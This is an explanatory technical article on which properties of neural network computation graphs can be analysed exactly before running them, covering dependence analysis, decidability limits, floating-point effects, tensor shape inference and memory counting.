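# Which properties of neural network computation graphs and AI agent workflows can be analysed exactly before they run

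## What does it mean to analyse a computation graph exactly before it runs?

A computation graph is a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges carry data between them. Machine-learning software runs neural networks in this form. Many AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task over several steps, run as a coarser graph whose nodes are whole steps. The graph often exists before any data arrive, so an engineer can ask in advance how much memory a run will take, or whether any input could produce a certain output. A computer can answer some of these questions exactly in milliseconds. Others have exact answers that would take any computer too long to find, and for others still, mathematicians have proved that no general method exists.

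For example, a computation graph might take two numbers x₁ and x₂ and compute a = 2x₁ + 1, b = 3x₂, c = a + b and y = max(0, c). Its edges go from x₁ to a, from x₂ to b, from a and b to c, and from c to y. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines a neural network as a directed acyclic graph like this one, which means that every edge has a direction and no path along the edges returns to its starting point.

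The arrows show dataflow, meaning which operation needs which results. They don't determine whether a or b comes first, and any order that places each operation after its inputs gives the same y. Control flow determines which operations run, in what order and how often. In the example, all four run once whatever the inputs, but in a graph with a branch, which operations run can depend on the data. *TensorFlow* (2016), a paper on Google's machine-learning framework, describes a Switch operation that sends data down one of two paths according to a value computed during the run. The other path receives a "dead" value, which passes through later operations until it reaches a Merge operation. TensorFlow still builds and optimises the complete graph before executing it, according to *Dynamic Control Flow in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2018), but the graph alone no longer determines which operations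 will do any work.

### ReLU layers and transformers

A function is affine if it only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds. For example, 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 is affine, but x₁x₂ is not. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) layer takes a list of numbers x and computes Wx + b, where W is a table of constants and b is a list of constants, both fixed by training. It then applies the ReLU, max(0, z), to each result z, which replaces negative values with zero. The ReLU is a single operation that runs whatever the sign of z, so the control flow stays fixed. It is also affine on each side of zero, so a network of such layers is piecewise affine. This means that the network's input space splits into finitely many regions, at most one for each on-or-off pattern of its ReLUs, and the network is affine within each region. Exact results about the outputs of ReLU networks depend on this structure, much as exact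 results about loops depend on affine array indices.

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Its characteristic operation is attention. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by trained constants to compute three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update one position, the layer multiplies that position's query, entry by entry, with the key of each position it may draw on and adds up the products, which gives one score per key. It divides the scores by a constant and applies a softmax, which replaces each score s with exp(s) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The attention step outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by these results. A small feedforward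 network, in which data only move forward, then processes each position separately. A model repeats both steps over many layers, and the final output of a language model is a probability for every possible next token.

In a standard transformer, the attention weights depend on the text, but the list of operations depends only on the text's length, so for a given length the control flow is as fixed as a ReLU network's. The transformer lacks a ReLU network's affine structure because the attention layer multiplies queries by keys, both computed from the input, and the softmax adds exponentials. Albarghouthi describes a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, as an infinite family of acyclic graphs, one for each input length. The same description fits a transformer, so an analysis of the graph for 100 tokens proves nothing about the graph for 101.

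### Sound, complete, exact

Static analysis means deriving facts about a program or graph without running it. In their lecture notes *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) contrast it with testing, which can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none. A static analysis can cover all runs at once, and the field has terms for how well it covers them.

Suppose a program reads a number x between −3 and 3, computes s = x · x, and outputs −1 if s is negative and 1 otherwise. The first branch never runs, because the square of a real number is never negative. An analysis that tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity may miss this. If it multiplies [−3, 3] by itself as though the two factors could vary independently, it gets [−9, 9] for s. That interval includes negative numbers, so the analysis keeps both branches and reports −1 and 1 as possible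 outputs.

This analysis is *sound* because it includes every output that can occur, but it is not *exact* because it also includes −1, which cannot occur. Computer scientists call this an over-approximation. The analysis correctly proves that the program never outputs 5, and it raises a false alarm only when someone checks for −1. An analysis that discarded the second branch would be unsound and far more dangerous to rely on.

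*Completeness* is the converse of soundness and means that the analysis can establish every property of the relevant kind that holds. Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview of a general theory of approximating programs, explains that unsound tools give false negatives, passing programs that are wrong, and incomplete tools give false alarms. An exact analysis gives neither, because it reports a behaviour if and only if that behaviour can occur.

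### What one can ask

Questions about *structure* concern the graph itself, such as which operations depend on which, what shape each array of numbers has, and how many multiplications a run requires. In the four-operation graph, y depends on both inputs, a and b could run in parallel, and a run requires two multiplications, two additions and a comparison with zero. These answers hold for every input, and finding them only requires traversing the graph.

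Questions about *values* concern which outputs are possible. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, then a lies between 1 and 3 and b between 0 and 3, so y can take every value from 1 to 6 and no other. The interval arithmetic that failed on x · x is exact here because no input reaches c by two routes. In real networks, nearly every input reaches nearly every neuron by many routes, which causes errors. Urban and Miné (2021) note in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that each step of an interval analysis may lose some precision and that these losses can accumulate.

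Behaviour over runs of unbounded length is harder still. For example, if x₂ stays at −1 and each y becomes the next x₁, every round computes max(0, 2x₁ − 2). The loop stops when y exceeds 1,000. Starting from 3, the values go 4, 6, 10, 18 and pass 1,000 on the tenth round. Starting from 2, they stay at 2, and starting from 1, they drop to 0 and stay there, so in both cases the loop never stops. A little algebra settles this case, but no such method works for loops in general, including those in which an agent keeps calling a language model until the task looks finished.

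### Exact with respect to a model

An exact answer is exact about a mathematical model of the program, and the model may differ from what the computer does. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic (the rounded arithmetic that computers use for fractions and very large numbers), adding 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 1 from left to right gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0 because −10²⁰ + 1 is rounded to −10²⁰. With real numbers, both sums are 1. A branch that runs only if the two sums differ will therefore run on the computer, even though an analysis that is exact over the real numbers would rule it out.

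Urban and Miné note that even complete methods for verifying neural networks typically guarantee soundness only for real numbers, ignoring rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says the resulting discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs. It adds that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, omits implementation details needed to account for rounding.

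How much this matters depends on who made the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified tool that certifies images. A certificate means that no image within a set distance is classified differently. The tool is sound over the reals, and its deliberate caution might also absorb rounding errors. On three ordinarily trained networks, a search through 8-bit images at the standard distances found no false certificate. Murray then altered a network that classifies handwritten digits, adding a million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes nearly cancel in real arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of those the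 search now found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The search was incomplete, so 24 is a lower bound. The tool made no error in real arithmetic, and the false certificates arose entirely because the network ran in floating-point arithmetic instead.

Similarly, an exact result about a workflow graph, a developer's chart of the steps an agent is allowed to take, applies to the agent only if the software enforces the chart.

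### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some questions cannot be answered exactly even when everyone agrees on the model. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program P eventually stops when it runs on an input x. No algorithm does this correctly for every P and x, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses the algorithm to check whether that program halts on its own text, and then does the opposite, looping forever if the program halts and stopping if it does not. When run on its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist.

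Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the impossibility to almost every question about what programs compute. In the usual modern form of Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on a program's input-output behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program computes the square of its input. Given any program P and input x, we could build a new program that first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then returns the square of its own input. The new program computes squares if and only if P halts on x, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. Similarly, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether a branch is dead, because a statement placed after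 the call to P can run only if P halts.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the program text, such as whether a program contains a loop, which is partly why structural questions about graphs are so much easier. It also applies only to methods that must work for *all* programs, and Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". Urban and Miné explain that a tool builder must give up full automation, accept only some programs, or put up with false alarms and analyses that never finish. Exact automatic analysis accepts only some programs.

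In fixed precision, where every number occupies a constant number of bits, a fixed feedforward network with a fixed number of inputs can receive only finitely many combinations of input values. An algorithm can run the network on each combination and record the outputs, which gives an exact answer to every question about its input-output behaviour. Such questions are therefore *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always halts with the right answer, however long it takes. The fact that the network always halts would not be enough to guarantee this. Rice proved that such questions can be undecidable even for programs that halt on every input, and noted that the same holds for the primitive recursive functions, roughly those that need only loops whose length is known before they start.

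Whether a program halts can also be decided in principle on any physical computer, because its memory is finite. A program confined to finite memory must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. But a machine with a million two-state parts has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which is too many for this check to be practical.

### Decidable is not feasible

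The network's possible inputs are also finite in number but too many to check one by one. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Each 8-bit pixel takes one of 256 values, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. A computer that checked 10^24 images a second would need about 10^1864 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Checking only small changes to one image is still infeasible. If each pixel of a mid-grey image can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374.

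Useful exact methods must therefore exploit structure and avoid listing cases. Complexity theory describes the limits of any method by studying how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the question. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. "Does some input drive this network's output above 10?" is a question of this kind, because the input itself is the evidence and one run checks it. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated quickly into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case, although good solvers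 often do much better on the instances that people care about. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

*EXPSPACE-complete* problems are harder. They are the hardest problems in EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most exponentially with the size of the question. A classic example is deciding whether two text-search patterns match exactly the same strings, when the patterns may use a shorthand for "this piece, twice". Nesting this shorthand lets a short pattern describe extremely long strings. EXPSPACE-complete problems are decidable, but every algorithm for them provably needs, on some questions, more memory than any fixed power of the question's size.

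## Why can dependences in affine loops be found exactly?

The nodes of a neural network's computation graph are usually large operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each one contains a loop that may perform millions of multiplications, and each multiplication needs certain earlier results, which are called its dependences. A compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, must find the dependences in a loop before it can safely reorder the steps. It can find all of them exactly in an affine loop, for every input size at once and without running the loop, because one step uses a value written by another only when certain affine inequalities have a solution in whole numbers, and an algorithm can always determine whether they do.

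This way of describing loops is called the *polyhedral model*. Each execution of a statement is a separate point with whole-number coordinates, and a few inequalities describe all the points together. *Presburger Formulas and Polyhedral Compilation* (Verdoolaege, 2016) explains that a program can have very many of these executions, possibly infinitely many, so compilers describe them with formulas instead of listing them.

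### A convolution, step by step

A convolution slides a short list of weights along a list of inputs and outputs a weighted sum at each position. Many image-recognition networks use a two-dimensional version. With ten inputs x[0] to x[9], three weights and eight outputs, the one-dimensional version is

```
for i = 0 to 7
    y[i] = 0                           (A)
    for k = 0 to 2
        y[i] = y[i] + w[k] * x[i+k]    (B)
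```

Statement B runs once for each pair (i, k) with 0 ≤ i ≤ 7 and 0 ≤ k ≤ 2. This set of pairs, called B's *iteration domain*, contains 8 × 3 = 24 pairs, so the loop performs 24 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition).

The *access relation* links each point to the array cells it reads or writes. Step (i, k) of B reads w[k], x[i+k] and y[i], and writes y[i]. Since i + k takes every value from 0 to 9, the loop reads all ten cells of x.

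The *execution order* is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. Step (i′, k′) runs before step (i, k) if i′ < i, or if i′ = i and k′ < k. For each i, statement A runs before all three steps of B.

The final task is to find the last write before each read. When B reads y[i] at step (i, k), a step (i′, k′) of B is a candidate if it wrote to the same cell (i′ = i), ran earlier (k′ < k) and is within the loop's bounds (0 ≤ k′ ≤ 2). If k is at least 1, the latest candidate is (i, k−1), which wrote the value being read. If k is 0, there are no candidates, and the value is the zero that A wrote.

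The 24 steps therefore form eight separate chains of three, and eight processors could finish them in three rounds. A compiler may interleave the chains in any way, and every addition will still receive the same two numbers, so even the rounding errors stay the same. Changing the order within a chain could alter the rounding errors.

The access relation for x also shows when each output can be computed. The output y[0] uses x[0], x[1] and x[2], so if another layer is still producing the inputs, y[0] can be computed once those three exist. In general, the last input needed for y[i] is x[i+2].

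Finding the *last* write before each read matters because counting all earlier writes can make independent rounds of a loop look dependent. Verdoolaege gives the example of a loop that, in each of n rounds, stores a result in a single variable t and then reads t. If every earlier write to t counts as a dependence, there are n(n+1)/2 dependences, or 500,500 for a thousand rounds, and the rounds seem to have to run one after another. But each read receives only the value written in its own round, so only 1,000 of these dependences carry a value. A compiler that has established this can give each round its own copy of t and run all the rounds at once.

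### Static control programs

Feautrier (1991), in *Dataflow Analysis of Array and Scalar References*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm for a whole class of programs, the static control programs. Its conditions are:

- The only control structures are sequences of statements and `for` loops whose counter rises by one each time.
- Every loop bound is an affine function of constants, the counters of outer loops and *structure parameters*, which are whole numbers such as array sizes that the program sets once.
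- Every array index is an affine function of the loop counters and the structure parameters.

Feautrier also assumed that no index runs past the end of its array. His language had no `while` loops, no procedures and no `if` statements around other statements. But later definitions of the class allow an `if` whose condition is affine, such as `i > k`.

None of these conditions restricts the arithmetic on the stored numbers, because the analysis does not use their values. Attention is not affine in its input, but the loop that computes its scores, `s[i][j] = s[i][j] + q[i][d] * key[j][d]`, has affine indices. Its dependences are therefore as easy to find as those of the convolution. The number of tokens can be a structure parameter, so the result holds for texts of any length.

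For each read, Feautrier's algorithm goes through the statements that write to the same array and sets up the three requirements from the convolution (same cell, earlier, exists). Expressing "earlier" with affine conditions requires separate cases, because the two steps may first differ in the outermost loop counter, the next one, and so on. In each case, the requirements describe the whole-number points of a polyhedron, and the algorithm looks for the lexicographically largest one.

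The algorithm does this by *parametric integer programming*. Ordinary integer programming finds the best whole-number solution of a set of inequalities whose constants are known. The parametric version leaves some of those constants as symbols, here the coordinates of the reading step and the structure parameters. When how the solver proceeds depends on the sign of an expression in these symbols, it splits the problem into two cases, so the answer is a decision tree. The algorithm then compares the candidates from all the cases and statements and keeps the latest.

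Feautrier's example is the multiplication of two polynomials, which is another convolution. The program first sets every c[k] to zero, then runs i and j from 0 to n and adds a[i] * b[j] to c[i+j]. The step that last wrote the same cell must have the same sum i + j and a smaller i, so the latest candidate is (i−1, j+1). This step exists if i ≥ 1 and j < n. Otherwise, the value is the initial zero. The chains of dependences run diagonally across the iteration domain, a pattern that is easy to miss by eye and can't be drawn in four dimensions.

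The restriction to whole numbers is also essential. Suppose one loop writes x[2i−1] for i from 1 to n, and another reads x[k] for k from 1 to 2n−1. The step that writes x[k] would be i = (k+1)/2. For k = 2 this is 1.5, so an analysis over the real numbers would report a dependence on a step that doesn't exist. Feautrier's decision trees can therefore contain whole-number division by a constant, which here tests whether k is odd.

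The results also identify reads of memory that the program has not filled, which have no source, and dead code, which contributes to no output. The analysis also distinguishes loops that look almost alike. If a loop sets a[i] to a[i+1] as i increases, every read receives an original value and all the steps can run in parallel. If it sets a[i] to a[i−1], every read receives the value just written, and the array fills with copies of a[0].

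On a low-end workstation of the time, the analysis took from 0.6 seconds for a ten-line program to 82 seconds for a fifty-line program with loops nested four deep. Feautrier expected people to use it only on small kernels and speed-critical code. Matrix multiplications and convolutions are loops of this kind.

### Presburger arithmetic

The search always succeeds because *Presburger arithmetic* is decidable, as Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929. It consists of the statements about whole numbers that can be written with addition, comparison, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". It allows 3i, which is short for i + i + i, but Verdoolaege notes that it doesn't allow multiplying a variable by another variable or by an unknown constant.

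One way to decide whether a statement is true is to replace each "there exists" in turn with an equivalent condition on the remaining variables. For example, "there exists a k′ with 0 ≤ k′ < k" becomes "k ≥ 1", and "there exists a j with i = 2j" becomes "i is even". Any "for all" can be rewritten as "there does not exist ... not", so the same procedure removes it. Once all the variables are gone, a computer can check the remaining comparisons between known numbers.

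"Step p wrote the value that step r reads" is a Presburger statement for any static control program. It means that p wrote the cell that r reads, p came before r, and no step between them wrote the same cell. Rice's theorem does not rule out exact analysis here, because these programs are too restricted to encode the halting problem.

Any Presburger statement can be decided, but in the worst case the time needed grows at least doubly exponentially with the statement's length, as 2 raised to a power that is itself exponential. The method is still practical for compilers because the statements that come from loops are short and have only a few variables per loop.

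### Counting points and memory traffic

If the convolution has n outputs and m weights, its iteration domain contains nm points and it reads n + m − 1 inputs. Both formulas come from counting the whole-number points in a set. For a simple loop nest, the number of iterations of the innermost loop is its upper bound minus its lower bound plus one, and the total is the sum of these counts over the loop outside it. For example, in a language model whose tokens may only attend to themselves and earlier tokens, the i-th token has i attention scores, so n tokens have 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n+1)/2 scores.

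Some counts need rounding. A convolution with three weights that moves two positions at a time produces ⌊(n−3)/2⌋ + 1 outputs from n ≥ 3 inputs, where the brackets mean rounding down, so ten inputs give four outputs. For more complicated sets, there is software such as barvinok, which counts the elements of Presburger sets and relations (Verdoolaege, 2022, *Integer Set Library (isl)*). These counts can contain products of sizes, such as nm, even though the descriptions of the sets cannot. Adding up such counts over a whole model gives its operation count.

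Counting can also give a lower bound on how much data a program must move, which often takes more time and energy than the arithmetic. *Automated Derivation of Parametric Data Movement Lower Bounds for Affine Programs* (Olivry, Langou and colleagues, 2019) presents IOLB, a tool that derives these bounds automatically. It assumes a fast memory that holds S numbers and a slow memory of unlimited size, and gives a lower bound on how many numbers the program must load from slow memory in any valid order of its steps.

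Their introductory example multiplies each of N numbers A[i] by each of M factors C[t] in turn, which takes MN steps. The argument divides a run into segments of exactly S loads, except that the last may have fewer. Fast memory holds at most S numbers when a segment begins, and at most S more are loaded during it, so its steps can use at most 2S numbers from outside the segment. Each different t requires its own C[t], and each different i requires its own running product. A segment can therefore include at most 2S values each of t and i, and so at most 4S² steps. The full run needs about MN/(4S²) segments, or about MN/(4S) loads. With M = N = 1,000 and S = 100, any order of the steps needs at least about 2,500 loads. A finer argument raises the bound by a factor of four.

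IOLB produced nontrivial lower bounds on data movement for all 30 programs in PolyBench, a standard collection of affine loops. Olivry and colleagues wrote efficient execution orders for these programs by hand, and in 11 cases the order needed no more data movement than the bound, which shows that neither can be improved. In the other cases a gap remains. The tool starts from exact dependences, but the bound it derives from them is only guaranteed not to be too high. IOLB also assumes that the program never recomputes a value to avoid loading it.

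### Layers in a pipeline

*Compiling Neural Networks for a Computational Memory Accelerator* (Kourtis, Dazzi and colleagues, 2020), an early application to neural networks, describes a compiler for an unusual chip whose memory cells both store a layer's weights and perform the multiplication. Rewriting the cells can take as long as a minute, so the chip can't load one layer after another. Instead, the compiler assigns each convolution its own core, and data flow from core to core. As numbers arrive, each core must check whether it has enough of them for its next step.

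The compiler works this out in advance from the access relations. For each step of the receiving layer, it finds the last write that this step or any earlier step depends on. It then reverses the relation to find the latest step that can run once each number arrives. In the convolution above, all outputs up to y[j−2] can run once x[j] arrives. Suppose the first layer produces one input per time unit and the second computes one output per time unit. If the second layer waited for all ten inputs, the two layers would take 10 + 8 = 18 units. With the exact relation, y[0] runs in the fourth unit and y[7], the last output, runs in the eleventh. Kourtis and colleagues tested their prototype only in a simulator and described it as at an early stage.

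The same information also helps decide where to store values. In this pipeline, nothing reads x[j] after y[j] has been computed, so the program can store x[j] in cell j mod 4 (the remainder when j is divided by four) and use four cells instead of ten. Presburger arithmetic allows remainders by a fixed number, so a compiler can verify for every input length that no value is overwritten before its last use.

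Programmers no longer have to write these algorithms themselves. *isl a primer* (Kun, 2025) describes isl, the open-source library that Kourtis and colleagues used, and the Fast Presburger Library, a port of isl in MLIR. MLIR is a toolkit for building compilers that is widely used in machine learning. Kun also notes that the major compilers with polyhedral optimisation have implemented it from scratch.

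### Three changes that break the method

Suppose the index comes from data, so that the convolution reads x[idx[i]] instead of x[i+k]. Language models do something similar in their first layer, the embedding lookup, where each token's number selects a row from a table of vectors. The loop still performs 24 multiply-adds, and its steps still form eight chains of three. But idx[0] could be any number from 0 to 9, so if another layer produces x, y[0] can't safely start until all ten inputs exist. In a finished language model, the table is constant, so the order of the reads doesn't matter and the only unknown is which rows the model will read. That unknown matters more during training, because the program also updates the selected rows, and two updates affect the same row whenever the same token occurs twice.

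Feautrier used a survey of more than 100,000 lines of code to estimate how common such indices are. In it, 34% of all indices were not linear and another 13% were only partly linear. He expected that preprocessing would make most of these analysable, and that the only significant exceptions would be array elements used as indices, about 7% of the total. The survey dates from 1989, so it provides little evidence about neural networks.

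Programs often store a table with m columns as one long list, with the entry in row r and column c at position r·m + c. This index is affine if m is a known number such as 64, but not if m is a parameter. A person can easily see that two different entries never share a position, because c is always less than m, but Presburger arithmetic can't express this statement because it doesn't allow unknowns to be multiplied together. No general algorithm can decide every statement that multiplies unknowns, because these include whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no algorithm can always answer that question.

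Compilers can often avoid the problem by keeping the table two-dimensional, so that the indices are r and c, or by compiling a separate version for each m. If the product nm appears as a loop bound, they can replace it with a single new parameter p. This is sound, but it discards the fact that p is a multiple of n, so the analysis may report dependences that do not exist.

Suppose the inner loop of the convolution is a `while` loop that adds terms only while y[i] is below 5 and k is at most 2. The iteration domain then depends on the numbers in x and w. If step (i, 2) runs, it still gets its value from step (i, 1). But the number of multiply-adds could be anything from 8 to 24, and without the limit on k, this number would have no upper bound. A later statement that reads y[i] could receive its value from any of three steps.

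### Fuzzy answers and Klimov's extension

One remedy is to accept an over-approximation. *Fuzzy array dataflow analysis*, which Denis Barthou, Jean-François Collard and Feautrier published in 1997, allows arbitrary conditions and `while` loops. Where it can't identify the step that wrote a value, it returns a set of steps that might have. This is enough if the compiler only uses the analysis to run steps in parallel, since it can make the step that reads the value wait for every step in the set.

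Klimov (2015), in *Yet Another Way of Building Exact Polyhedral Model for Weakly Dynamic Affine Programs*, needed more than a set of possible sources for each value read. He was translating whole programs into a form in which each step sends its result directly to the steps that use it, and a set of candidates doesn't determine where to send it. One of his examples finds the largest number in a list by setting r to 0 and then, for i from 1 to n, replacing r with x[i] if r < x[i]. When step 4 reads r, the value may come from the initial 0 or from step 1, 2 or 3, depending on the data. A fuzzy analysis returns all four possible sources, and the set grows with i.

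Klimov's solution is to make every step write to r. Step i writes x[i] if its test succeeds and writes the old value of r again if it fails. Each step then always reads what the previous step wrote, so the dependence is exact and affine. The original source of a value can be found by checking the earlier steps in reverse order until reaching one whose test succeeded. If the list begins 3, 1, 5, the tests in steps 1 and 3 succeed and the test in step 2 fails, so step 4 reads the value from step 3, and step 3 reads the value from step 1, which step 2 wrote again.

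According to Klimov, the researchers who developed fuzzy analysis claimed that nothing more could be done for conditions like this. He replied that this depends on the form of the answer. A decision tree for the original source would need a branch for every earlier test, so no finite tree works for all n, but a few equations that refer back to themselves do. In his analysis of bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, running the steps one after another takes time n(n+1)/2, but the exact dependences allow a parallel version that takes 2n. For 100 items, that is 200 instead of 5,050.

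"Exact" has a narrower meaning here than for static control programs. Klimov's equations give the correct source for any combination of test results, but those results are known only during the run. The equations also don't show which combinations can occur. If a program tested whether x · x is negative, the equations would still include the branch that never runs.

The extension covers arbitrary `if` statements but not `while` loops. To summarise what a loop writes, Klimov's algorithm searches for the last iteration that wrote to a given cell, and this search needs an affine upper bound. If a programmer can guarantee that a `while` loop never exceeds, say, 100 iterations, they can rewrite it as a `for` loop of 100 iterations with an `if` inside, which the algorithm can handle.

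## Which tensor shapes, memory needs and operation counts are known in advance?

An engineer checking whether a model will fit on a chip can usually ignore the loops inside each operation and look only at the arrays, called *tensors*, that pass between operations. A tensor's *shape* lists its size along each dimension, and its *rank* is the number of dimensions, so a table with 1,000 rows and 64 columns has shape 1,000 × 64 and rank 2. For most operations, the shapes of the inputs alone determine the shape of the output. If this holds throughout a graph, a compiler can find every shape before the run and use the shapes to calculate exact operation counts and tensor sizes.

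### One rule per operation

*Shape inference* starts from the shapes of a graph's inputs and applies one rule per operation, passing each resulting shape along the edges. Multiplying a p × q matrix by a q × r matrix gives a p × r matrix. The inner sizes must match, so if one is 64 and the other is 128, a compiler can report the error before any data arrive. A softmax or a ReLU keeps the shape of its input. Concatenation, which joins tensors end to end along one dimension, adds their sizes in that dimension.

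PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, applies these rules by running the program on "fake" tensors, which have shapes but no data. PyTorch's *torch.export Programming Model* (2024), last updated in January 2026, explains that every operation needs a fake implementation as well as a real one. For example, `index_select` copies chosen rows from a table. Its fake version counts the row numbers it receives, without reading their values, and returns an empty table with that many rows. The output shape of an embedding lookup can therefore be worked out exactly in advance, even though the text determines which rows are copied.

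### One attention head, and the memory for a thousand tokens

An attention head is one copy of the attention calculation, and a model runs many heads in parallel. Suppose the text has n tokens, each token's vector has 4,096 entries, and each query, key and value in a head has 64. Multiplying a p × q matrix by a q × r matrix takes pqr multiply-adds, because each of the pr entries in the product takes q.

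| Operation | Output shape | Multiply-adds | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the queries (the keys and values cost the same again) | n × 64 | 4,096 × 64 × n | 262 million |
| Multiply queries by keys | n × n | 64n² | 64 million |
| Apply the softmax | n × n | none | none |
| Average the values | n × 64 | 64n² | 64 million |

For a text of n tokens, the two products inside the attention step take 128n² multiply-adds in total, and computing the queries, keys and values takes 786,432n. The two products therefore take fewer multiply-adds than computing the queries, keys and values for texts shorter than 6,144 tokens, and more for longer ones.

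These counts are exact for the operations in the graph, but software may compute the same result with different operations. If tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, 500,500 of the million scores are needed. Computing all the scores and discarding the unneeded ones takes 64 million multiply-adds, while skipping the unneeded ones takes about 32 million.

Memory needs can also be calculated in advance. A model that generates text one token at a time usually stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Suppose the model has 32 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value per token, each with 4,096 numbers across all heads, at 2 bytes per number. Each token then takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or 512 KiB (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes). A text of 1,000 tokens takes 500 MiB (1 MiB is 1,024 KiB). In some models, several heads share one set of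 keys and values. If groups of eight heads share, each token takes only 64 KiB.

### Letters in place of numbers

Shape inference works with symbols as well as numbers, so the table above holds for every n. A compiler can therefore prepare one program for texts of any length.

Symbols are easy to handle when the constraints between them are affine equalities. If a matrix product has inner sizes m and n + 2, the two must be equal, so the compiler replaces m with n + 2 everywhere. *DLCB* (Collins, Brandon and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA compiler that works largely by such substitutions. Each operation adds equalities to a list, and a small solver rewrites the list until none of its ten rules applies. Sizes that the solver finds to be constant go straight into the compiled code. The others become parameters, and each time the code runs, a short program on the main processor computes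 them and checks any unsolved equations.

Reshaping is harder to analyse. It rearranges a tensor's entries into a new shape, so the product of the sizes must stay the same. Splitting an n × 4,096 table into n × 64 × 64 is easy to check, because the only unknown, n, appears once in each shape. But reshaping an a × b table into c × d requires ab = cd, which multiplies unknowns. If the program specifies only c, then d must be ab/c, and the compiler must also check that this is a whole number.

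Each shape check is trivial once the sizes are numbers, but no algorithm can always decide in advance whether a program can run for *some* input sizes. Concatenation adds sizes and flattening a table into a list multiplies them, so a program can require any two polynomials in its input sizes to be equal. Matiyasevich showed that no algorithm can always decide whether such an equation has a whole-number solution.

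Real programs are rarely this contrived. *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors in Deep Neural Network* (2021) presents PyTea, a checker that collects the shape constraints of a PyTorch program and passes them to Z3, a general-purpose solver. *Tensors Fitting Perfectly* (2021) notes that modern solvers can solve most constraints of this kind, but only if the programs of interest stay within a decidable subset. Collins and colleagues report that their ten rules have sufficed for every real program they have encountered. However, their compiler can leave an equation unsolved until launch, so the rules may have sufficed without solving every equation in advance.

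Unknown rank is harder still to handle, because even the number of dimensions is unknown. Collins and colleagues compile once the actual shapes are known. PyTorch's developers chose not to support programs whose inputs change rank, which they say are rare in deep learning.

### Sizes that depend on the data

The output size of some operations depends on the values in the tensor. `nonzero` returns the positions of all nonzero entries, so it returns two positions for [0, 5, 0, 2] and none for [0, 0, 0, 0]. For n entries, shape inference can establish only that the output length lies between 0 and n. Selecting entries with a Boolean mask, a list of true and false values, gives the same range. `unique`, which lists each distinct value once, returns between 1 and n entries for a non-empty input. Object detectors have this problem too, because the number of objects they find depends on the image.

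For an arbitrary input with n entries, the output length of `nonzero` can be anything from 0 to n, so that range is exact. Inside a network, the range may include lengths that never occur. For example, if `nonzero` follows a softmax, every entry is positive in real arithmetic, so the length is always n. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, exp(−200) rounds to zero, so the length can be smaller. A shape rule can't determine which lengths are possible in such cases, because they depend on the values the network can produce.

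*SoD²* (Niu, Agrawal and Ren, 2024) sorts the 150 operations of the ONNX file format by what determines their output shape. For matrix multiplication, convolution and softmax, the output shape depends only on the input shapes. For `Reshape` and `Range`, it also depends on some input values, such as the shape requested from `Reshape`. For `Nonzero` and `If`, it is known only once the operation runs. An operation can move between these groups. For example, when the requested shape is a constant, the output shape of `Reshape` is as predictable as that of matrix multiplication.

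A compiler can continue its analysis even when a size depends on data. For example, it can call the length of the `nonzero` result k. If the program then looks up a vector of 64 numbers for each position, the result has shape k × 64. Storing it takes space for exactly 64k numbers, which is at most 64n for an input of n elements, although k is unknown until the program runs.

### How PyTorch captures a graph

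Before a compiler can analyse a PyTorch model, it has to extract a graph from an ordinary Python program. `torch.export` does this by *tracing*, or running the program on an example input and recording the operations. It treats input sizes as constants unless the developer declares them dynamic. A dynamic size becomes a symbol, but PyTorch also stores its value from the example.

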